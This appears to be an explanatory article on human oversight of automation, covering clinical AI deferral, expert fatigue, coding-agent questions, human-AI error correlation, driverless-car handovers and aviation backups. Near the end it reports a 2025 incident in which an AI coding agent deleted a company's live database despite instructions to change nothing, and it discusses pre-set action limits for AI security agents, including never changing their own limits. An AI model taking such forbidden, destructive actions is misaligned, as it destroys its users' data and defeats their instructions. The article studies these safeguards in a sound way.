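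Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the system hid the predictions likely to mislead them and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The system could identify these predictions almost perfectly because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. The AI made 135 predictions across 45 patients, and the system withheld 28, nearly all of them wrong.

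The results for those 28 predictions were as follows:

| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Missed diagnosis, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |

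Wrong predictions made the clinicians significantly less accurate than they were without AI. Hiding the predictions partly restored their accuracy, to 55 per cent, which was not statistically significantly lower than the 62 per cent they achieved without AI. Unnecessary treatment returned to its original level. But clinicians failed to treat 42 per cent of the patients who needed treatment, a significant increase from 31 per cent without AI. Missed diagnoses also rose, but not significantly.

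Jabbour and colleagues suggested two reasons. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have found the conditions with visible predictions easier to keep in mind. A clinician who sees "heart failure: likely" next to a blank for pneumonia may treat only the heart failure. This could explain the difference from the wildlife experiment, in which each photograph required only one decision, so a deferral never left a blank beside other predictions.

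Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the rate of missed treatment was 2 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among those who had not. This suggests that practice may help, but the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant, and the experienced group also had more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

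The study separates two reasons why people do worse on deferred cases, which are that the cases are harder and, perhaps, that the handover itself affects decisions. Without AI, clinicians made the right treatment decision 76 per cent of the time for the 107 predictions that the AI mostly got right, and 62 per cent of the time for the 28 that it deferred. Their failure rate was therefore about 27 per cent overall and 38 per cent on the deferred decisions. This difference reflects difficulty shared by the AI and the clinicians, because the clinicians were working without AI. When clinicians knew that the AI had deferred, their failure rate on those decisions was 45 per cent. The extra 7 percentage points estimate the effect of the handover, although they could be due to chance. The two effects together give a coincident-failure ratio of about 1.7 (45 divided by 27).

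The clinicians did better overall with deferral, even though they did worse on the deferred decisions. Where they saw the AI's predictions, which were mostly correct, their accuracy rose from 76 to 83 per cent. With the same weighting, accuracy across all 135 decisions was about 73 per cent without AI, 75 per cent with every prediction shown and 77 per cent with deferral. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would conclude that deferral had worked and miss that more patients were going without a treatment they needed.

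A real system cannot look up the right diagnosis before it decides whether to defer. It would show some wrong predictions and hide more of the correct ones, so its benefits would probably be smaller. The clinicians were also answering an online survey, and they might have been more careful with real patients.

### Experts who tire

The deferral rule compares the person's accuracy with the model's, but a person's accuracy changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. In the early morning, they correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of the cases without cancer, but by late morning only 71.7 per cent. Accuracy can also change over months, as with the possible loss of skill among endoscopists who work with AI.

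Mou and colleagues therefore let the referral rule depend on time. Their model learns how an expert's accuracy typically changes over a session and tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right. If the expert seems to be tiring, the model refers fewer cases.

They tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The simulated experts' accuracy changed over time in the same pattern as that of three real people who had labelled such photographs. With an ordinary deferral system, the model and the expert together were right 90.4, 91.5 and 93.9 per cent of the time. When the system allowed for these changes, the figures rose to 93.7, 93.7 and 94.8 per cent. A smaller test, which replayed 200 actual answers from each of the three people, showed similar gains, but one person's gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

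Most of this improvement came from knowing the usual pattern in advance. Removing all information about the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. That information was more useful when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

These results give little evidence about what happens when people and the model find the same photographs hard. At any given moment, a simulated expert was equally likely to be wrong about every photograph, so the photographs that were hard for the model were no harder for the expert. The replayed answers are more realistic in this respect because they reflect which photographs people found hard, but they come from only three people. Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist over a working week and exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare. They have not tested the system with working clinicians.

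Tracking the expert's accuracy is also difficult in practice, because the system can observe the expert only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it may not detect when the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest that it could occasionally defer a case just to check.

### When a coding agent stops to ask

The models described so far sort cases one at a time. An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, and it can stop partway through to ask a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often this happens in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by analyzing questions and interruptions in 500,000 interactive sessions.

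Claude Code asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex. Accounts of Anthropic's study differ on what Claude Code did "more than twice as often" because Anthropic made two comparisons. In the main text of its report, Anthropic says Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In the list of main findings, which Kostov reposted on a professional forum in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Anthropic says that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

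The first comparison is better evidence that the agent recognises when it is uncertain, because the second also depends on how closely people were watching. If they paid less attention and interrupted half as often, the ratio would double even if the agent behaved the same.

Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21 per cent, to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12 per cent, and to get approval before acting in 11 per cent.

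Some of these requests should be easy for the user. A programmer asked for a missing password has it or knows where to find it, and only the user can say what they meant by a vague request. But choosing between two database designs may be hard for the user for the same reasons it was hard for the agent. The total number of questions therefore includes both handovers where the person has a clear advantage and handovers where they may have none.

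The study does not measure the quality of people's answers. It counts a user who picks the first option without reading the others the same as one who compares them carefully. It also does not establish that Claude Code asked at the right moments. Anthropic warned that some questions may have been unnecessary and that product features might have affected how often it asked. To estimate a conditional failure rate, researchers would need to know which questions concerned decisions the agent would have got wrong, and how often the user's answer was right.

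People also intervened without being asked. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a change from approving every action to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, so users did catch some problems that the agent had not raised. As with the recordings of drivers, the data do not include problems that nobody noticed.

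### Do people make different mistakes from AI?

Supporters of human oversight often argue that people and AI models differ too much to make the same mistakes. Ghanem makes a careful version of this argument about people who review software written by AI. People and models learn from different data, by different processes and for different purposes. A programmer may have learned from a painful failure at work, while a model has learned mostly from large collections of text and code.

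Ghanem also cites experiments with adversarial images, in which researchers change a picture slightly to make a model misclassify it. The same change often fools other models almost completely. It affects people only when they have very little time to look, and even then much less than it affects models. Ghanem concludes that a person's errors should be less correlated with a model's than another model's errors would be, which is a weaker claim than independence.

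Several studies from 2026 have measured these correlations, and most support the weaker claim. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and four AI models could detect synthetic images that might be used as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between being right on the same images was 0.66 to 0.84 for pairs of models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. (A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship.)

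*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared groups of three people with two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, on judgements about AI safety. The correlation in errors was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between the two models. The people were right on 62.5 per cent of items and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong.

These figures imply that the people would have corrected 37 per cent of Sonnet's errors. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 per cent of all items, and the people were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of all items. The people were wrong on the other 63 per cent of Sonnet's errors, compared with 37.5 per cent of all items. Both were wrong on 22 per cent of all items, whereas the product rule would predict 13 per cent, so the coincident-failure ratio is again about 1.7.

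The people would therefore be a useful check on Sonnet, and probably a better one than a second model of similar accuracy. But they would correct far fewer of its errors than the 62.5 per cent expected if their errors were independent of Sonnet's. The calculation also assumes that the person sees all of Sonnet's errors, whereas in a deferral system the person would see only those that Sonnet was uncertain about.

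How much people's errors overlap with an AI's depends heavily on the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people and AI made almost entirely different errors on one threat-detection task. On a fact-searching task, people correctly answered only 12 questions that the AI got wrong. All 12 were simple questions that a direct search could answer, such as which of an actress's films was the oldest. People may therefore be most useful on questions that seem too easy to refer to them.

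In other tasks, people and models err in similar ways. They learn by different processes but may still learn the same shortcuts. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI forecasts tended to be wrong in the same direction, quite strongly in one set of forecasts and more modestly in another. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could lead both people and language models to the wrong answer.

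Even where people and models make different mistakes, people may start to share the model's mistakes once they see its answer. Ghanem concedes that treating a person as naturally independent is the weakest part of the usual case for human oversight. He cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than programmers without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Ghanem's interpretation is that they adopted the assistant's assumptions when they read its suggestions. Most of these comparisons measured the correlation between human and model errors while people worked alone, so they may underestimate it for a reviewer who reads the AI's answer first.

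### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also go wrong by treating the AI's answer as new evidence when it is partly based on what they already know. Economists call this correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analysed it mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

Suppose a doctor initially thinks that a patient is as likely as not to have a disease. A blood test then gives a result that is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The odds are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. The doctor then consults an AI model that has only the same test result to go on, and its answer is also 80 per cent. This answer adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 80 per cent. But a doctor who treats the model's answer as separate evidence multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94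 per cent sure.

If the patient turns out to be healthy, the same test has led both the doctor and the model to the wrong answer. The doctor is also more confident in that answer than before asking the model, and may see less reason to order another test.

Amin and colleagues define the value of information as the amount by which it could reduce a person's expected loss if the person used it perfectly. If H is what the person knows and A is what the AI reports, the value that the AI adds is

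v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

The added value of the AI's report is the value of having both the report and what the person already knows, minus the value of what the person already knows. It is zero in the blood test example. People do not use information perfectly, so Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty for mistakes such as double counting. If the penalty is larger than the added value, the person makes worse decisions with the AI than without it, even when the AI's report is informative.

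Whether an AI model's help improves a person's decisions depends on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the overlap is small, people benefit even from a weak model. If it is intermediate, a weak model makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. If it is large, the best choice is always to let either the person or the AI decide alone. In all three cases, if the AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the AI alone eventually makes better decisions than a person assisted by it.

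Better models do not necessarily reduce the overlap between the AI's information and the doctor's. If a model extracts more from a fixed set of sources, such as a patient's records, the share of its information that the doctor already has stays about the same. To reduce the overlap, the doctor would need information from outside those records, perhaps from examining the patient.

This is a theoretical model, so it cannot show how often people count evidence twice or how large the penalty is in a particular hospital. But it explains why agreement between a doctor and an AI model may be weak evidence that both are right. Hiding the AI model's prediction when it defers a case prevents this double counting, because the doctor has no second answer to add. A misleading blood test can still lead the doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

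## Can a human backup be made more independent, or be replaced?

Most remedies remove one cause of joint failure and leave the others. For example, hiding an AI model's answer from a doctor prevents the answer from influencing the doctor, but a misleading blood test can still mislead both. Some remedies improve the person's chances of taking over successfully. Others remove the need for an urgent takeover, or reverse the roles so that the machine backs up the person.

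### More time to take over

An earlier takeover request helps when the handover would otherwise come too late. Many experiments give every driver seven seconds to take over, although some drivers need much longer than others. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* proposes that the car predict how long its driver will take to respond and add a margin.

To choose the margin, the researchers gave 57 drivers in a simulator seven seconds to avoid a crash scene ahead. They looked at how much of the seven seconds remained once the driver had responded. Drivers with more time left braked less hard and felt safer, but the benefit levelled off at five to six seconds. After each takeover, drivers also said how much more or less time they would have liked, and most wanted more. The proposed rule follows from those answers:

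- If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, add 6.35 seconds.
- If it is longer, add 5.30 seconds.

A driver predicted to respond in two seconds would get 8.35 seconds in total, and one predicted to need five would get 10.3. Oddly, the budget drops from 9.35 seconds to 8.4 when the predicted time rises from 3 seconds to 3.1. The average gap between these budgets and the drivers' stated preferences was 13 per cent smaller than with a fixed budget of seven seconds.

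This is evidence about comfort more than safety. Every driver avoided the crash, so the experiment could not show that more time prevents crashes. Nobody drove with the adaptive budget. All the drivers had the same seven seconds, so those with the most time left were those who had responded fastest. They may have been better drivers or had lighter traffic.

A car can also give early warning only of what it can detect or predict. At 100 km/h, it covers 232 metres in 8.35 seconds. If darkness or bad weather cuts the range of its laser sensors to 150 metres, as the engineer quoted by Yicai said it does, the car would have to slow to about 65 km/h to give the same warning of a stationary obstacle. The researchers intended the method mainly for handovers that are not time-critical. When another car suddenly cuts in, the system has to warn the driver or act at once. Adaptive budgets are therefore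 easiest to provide where the driver probably needs them least, such as at a motorway exit or at roadworks marked on the map.

Carmakers are still measuring how long drivers need to take over. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) describes a General Motors simulator in which volunteers play the phone game Candy Crush until the car asks for their attention. GM wants to alert drivers early enough, but it also wants to avoid takeovers when the car can cope, and a very early alert makes those more likely.

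### Separate instruments and regular practice

Extra time is little use to a person who has the same false information as the machine. The remedy is an instrument that works differently. Airbus, for example, offers a backup speed scale that uses the angle at which the wings meet the air to show pilots whether they are flying too fast or too slow. Ice in the airspeed probes does not affect that angle.

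The new instrument can fail too. False angle readings set off the dive on Qantas flight 72, and severe icing can block the probes and also jam the vanes that measure the angle. Pilots also have to use the instrument and believe it. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, most of the pilots who checked a working altimeter still strayed from their altitude.

Regular practice without the automation addresses lost skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. The pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had kept their hand-flying skill but had trouble keeping track of the flight, which indicates that pilots should practise more than hand flying. An airline could protect the weaker skill by having pilots navigate without the flight management computer.

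Ghanem recommends scheduled practice for people who review AI-written software, with a regular test of how many flaws they catch unaided. Practice plausibly helps, but there is little evidence that it lowers the failure rate in real emergencies. Drivers in simulators take over faster the second time, but the second takeover usually comes only minutes after the first.

Practice without automation also adds risk when it takes place on the job. If AI helps endoscopists find growths, they are slightly more likely to miss one in a patient examined on an AI-free day. Simulators avoid this risk, but private drivers have no employer to send them to train on one.

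### Planted faults

People who monitor a reliable machine tend to stop looking for its errors, partly because there are few to find. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched simulated bags for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did.

An employer can plant errors so that human backups encounter them more often. Airport security software, for example, inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and afterwards tells the screener that the weapon was a test. According to Ghanem, studies have found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is hard to reduce through training, but that people become vigilant again when the machine's reliability varies.

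Planted faults also let the employer measure how many errors a reviewer catches, since the employer knows where the faults are. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrules the machine with how often the machine is wrong. If the machine has a known error rate and the reviewer never overrules it, the reviewer is not really checking its work.

But the conditional failure rate is the share of the automation's own faults that a person misses, which can differ from the share of planted faults they miss. Suppose a programmer misses 10 per cent of the flaws that a colleague plants in some code and 30 per cent of those that an AI model introduces. The coincident-failure ratio is then 3, and a test with only planted flaws would understate the programmer's miss rate for the model's flaws by a factor of three. To measure that rate, somebody has to find the model's flaws by another method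 and repeat the work whenever the developers update the model.

The method suits work that can wait, such as software testing, where a tester can remove a planted flaw before the software goes to customers. It doesn't suit driving, because a car that swerved towards a lorry to keep its driver alert could cause a crash.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another way to protect a person's judgement is to ask for it first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrate. An AI system suggested replacements, some of them wrong. Some participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they still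 accepted some.

Participants liked these designs less and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also mainly helped people who said they enjoyed thinking hard.

A later test with professionals was less encouraging. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer first may have made them more stubborn as well as more independent of the AI, but it did not make them slower.

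The two results are compatible. A person who answers before seeing the machine's answer copies fewer of its errors but accepts fewer of its corrections, so the effect on accuracy depends on whether errors or corrections are more common. If the AI is usually right when it disagrees with the person, hospitals might do better to send disagreements to a third reader than to let that person settle them.

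Ghanem predicts that showing the machine's verdict first raises the coincident-failure ratio, but treats this as a hypothesis because nobody has measured the ratio both ways. Even if the prediction is correct, some cases would still be hard for both the person and the machine if the person answered first. A faint tumour, for example, is hard for a radiologist to see even if they haven't seen the AI's opinion.

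### Stopping first and asking for help afterwards

All these remedies still depend on how well a person performs under time pressure. A safe stop, ideally off the road, gives a remote worker or the passenger time to understand the problem. Nuclear designers similarly assume that operators will do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes of an accident.

This means no startled driver has to take over late and work out in a few seconds where the other cars are. The scene may still be confusing, but people usually understand confusing scenes better when they have minutes to study them. The car needs backup steering, brakes and power so it can stop after a fault. It also needs a working data link and enough remote staff, which Waymo did not have during the San Francisco power cut.

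The best evidence on cars that work this way comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Companies must report even trivial collisions involving automation to the US government, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only the collisions that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these per mile than human drivers.

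Over roughly 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less common. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one.

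This is strong evidence that a car can be safer than the average driver without anybody ready to take the wheel. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing handovers, because the people in the comparison were doing the driving themselves. Harkey, the president of the IIHS, pointed out in its article *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. A machine never gets drunk, so it might be much safer than they are however it deals with its own limits.

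Waymo's cars also drove in different conditions from human drivers. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) reports that they stayed off freeways and that half of their crashes happened on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven without passengers, so there were fewer people to injure. A larger share of Waymo's crashes than human drivers' happened in the dark, perhaps because its cars did more of their driving at night.

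Nobody has published a trial that isolates the effect of handovers. Such a trial would have to use one car model with one version of the software and change only what happens when the software reaches its limits. Half of the cars would ask a driver to take over, the other half would stop, and all of them would cover the same roads.

### The danger of standing still

A stopped car can cause a crash. On a quiet street other drivers go round it, but on a motorway the drivers behind don't expect it. A lorry at 65 mph whose driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 160 metres to stop. Avoiding a crash then depends on the lorry driver, who gets no takeover request.

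Two deaths in the United States show how serious this can be. On the evening of 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 was standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a lorry hit it and pushed it into another lorry, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes a similar crash in Mesa, Arizona, where a pickup truck ran into the back of a stationary Model 3 shortly after 3 am on 31 October, killing the Tesla's driver.

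The news site Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with the US road safety regulator. In each report, Tesla gave the car's speed as zero and its driver-assistance status as "Verified Engaged", and blacked out the crash description and software version as confidential.

Nobody outside Tesla therefore knows why either car stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* suggests that the car in the Florida crash may have braked for an obstacle that was not there, or that the driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car in place. If the car braked for nothing, the machine failed and the driver did not correct it in time. If the driver fell ill, the person failed first, and the machine's response left the car in a dangerous place. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* notes that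 carmakers must report a crash if such a system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, so the filings alone do not establish that the system stopped the cars.

Both cars had Level 2 assistance, so these are not failures of a Level 4 safe stop. Waymo's record is more relevant to that design and more reassuring. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 per cent less often than cars driven by people. If Waymo's cars had kept stopping without good reason, one would expect them to be rear-ended more often. But they were on city streets, where a following driver has more chance of stopping in time.

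The danger of stopping also depends on why the car stopped. In the earlier example, a car handed over 1,099 times in a million situations, and its driver failed 501 times. Suppose the car stopped instead, and 1 per cent of stops in ordinary conditions and 20 per cent of stops in fog led to a crash. There would be about 201 crashes, less than half as many as before. But 200 of them would still happen in fog, because the fog that made the car stop also hides it from the traffic behind.

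### Carmakers retreat from Level 3

Level 3 cars rely more openly than any others on the driver to take over urgently. In 2025 and 2026, the companies that had pioneered them in Europe and the United States largely gave them up. S&P Global (2026) reports that Stellantis shelved its system in 2025 and that BMW was dropping its own from the 7 Series. The German systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000 and worked only in good weather on approved motorways, at up to 60 km/h until regulators raised the speed limit.

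Mercedes-Benz was the first to sell a Level 3 system in the United States, for use at up to 40 mph in California and Nevada. WardsAuto reports that the company left the system out of the 2026 S-Class and fitted Level 2 assistance instead, while planning a faster Level 3 system and testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi. In *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (November 2026), DeMattia writes that the replacement can drive through a city from start to destination, as long as the driver pays attention and takes over when needed. According to St. John and Householder, by October 2026 no passenger car in production let its driver look away from the road.

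These decisions are not evidence that Level 3 handovers were dangerous. The companies cited high costs, weak demand and slow regulators, and too few people used the systems to produce useful crash statistics. Liability also mattered, because, as S&P Global notes, the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas the driver is responsible at Level 2.

The retreat may still have made the human backup's job harder. Buyers who might have had a Level 3 car now have one that can fail without warning, and they have to catch those failures themselves. S&P Global expects driver assistance of this kind to spread much faster than Level 3 up to 2030.

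General Motors is taking a different approach with a motorway system, due in 2028, that will let drivers look away. "We are not developing L3 autonomy," its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said in October 2026, as quoted by Walford (2026) in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Anderson distinguishes systems that need a ready human from those that do not, and wants GM to skip the first kind. GM's test cars have duplicate steering, braking and power supplies. Earlier reports said that a person would still have to drive on the slip roads. In that case, the car would still need a ready human unless it could wait safely for the person to take over.

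### When the machine is the backup

Engineers can also let the person do the work and make the machine the backup. The US Air Force has done this in F-16 fighters since 2014. The jets' automatic ground-collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have acted, so that it does not interfere with deliberate low flying.

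By 2021 the system had saved at least ten pilots, according to its makers and the Air Force. In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft dived. An instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover, and the system pulled the student's aircraft out of the dive.

Garmin's Autoland does something similar for small civil aircraft. A passenger can turn it on with a button, or it can engage by itself if the pilot stops responding. It then selects an airport, radios controllers and lands. It was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it landed a King Air near Denver after the plane lost cabin pressure. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but chose to leave the system in control. They might well have landed safely without it, so the incident is better evidence that the system works than that it saved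 their lives.

Such a pair can reasonably be expected to fail together less often. A turn that makes a pilot faint does not affect a computer. The computer also needs no time to work out what is happening, and it does not get bored or out of practice over years of waiting. Most of the ways automation weakens a human backup do not apply when a computer backs up a person.

The pilot and the collision system can still rely on the same information. A navigation fault that shows the aircraft in the wrong place on the map can mislead both. We can't tell from the list of saves how often this happens, because the list leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

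Cars provide better data, which show that a person and a machine can still struggle in the same conditions when the machine is the backup. Automatic emergency braking backs up a driver who has not reacted. In a 2022 study of crash records, Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS found that cars whose braking systems could detect pedestrians hit about 27 per cent fewer of them. She found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lights, where the driver and the system may have failed to detect the same people.

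An automatic backup can also act when it should not, as on Qantas flight 72. Suppose pilots need rescuing once in a million flights and a backup succeeds nine times out of ten. If it also causes a crash on one flight in two million, then in ten million flights it prevents nine crashes and causes five. Because the backup runs on every flight, even a low rate of false interventions can cancel most of the benefit. Designers therefore usually let the pilot override it, which makes the pilot the backup again for that one kind of failure.

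### Limits set before the emergency

An AI agent that defends a computer network may have only seconds to respond to an attack. If it has to ask a person first, that person either approves without thinking or answers too late. Ghanem proposes that a person decide in advance what the agent may do by itself. The agent can act at once if the action is easy to undo. Otherwise it has to wait for approval. If an action can neither wait nor be undone, the agent may not take it.

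Some of Ghanem's examples show how this would work:

| Action | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Sort and rank security alerts | Act without supervision, because sorting changes nothing on the network |
| Block a suspicious address | Act at once, with a block that expires automatically |
| Disconnect a server in live use | Act at once if somebody has tested automatic reconnection, otherwise wait |
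| Try out an attack on a live system | Wait for a person to approve each target |
| Change its own limits | Never, because this decision always belongs to a person |

Like a safe stop for a car, these limits on an agent take the urgency out of people's decisions. They also reduce the number of requests, which gives reviewers more time for each. Ghanem expects that checking a sample of an agent's reversible actions would catch more errors than approving every one, since people who approve hundreds of actions a day soon stop reading them. This is another untested hypothesis, and Ghanem's paper reports no experiment of its own.

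A 2025 accident supports the emphasis on reversibility. An AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. The company recovered the data from a stored copy. The vendor then separated test data from live data, made lost data easier to restore, and added a mode that let the agent plan but not act. All three changes work even if the agent ignores an instruction and nobody is watching.

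The weak point is judging what can be undone. An agent can unblock an address in a second, but if the address belonged to a hospital, unblocking it doesn't undo the hour the hospital spent without a connection. Nobody can recall an email or a leaked password. Many small reversible actions can also add up to something hard to reverse, such as when an agent blocks a thousand customers one at a time. A limit on actions per hour helps with this if somebody has set it in advance.

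The person who sets the limits has time to think, consult colleagues and test whether the undo button works. But they also have to imagine situations that have not happened yet, which designers of automation have always found difficult. If they overlook one, the mistake may affect every agent working under those limits.
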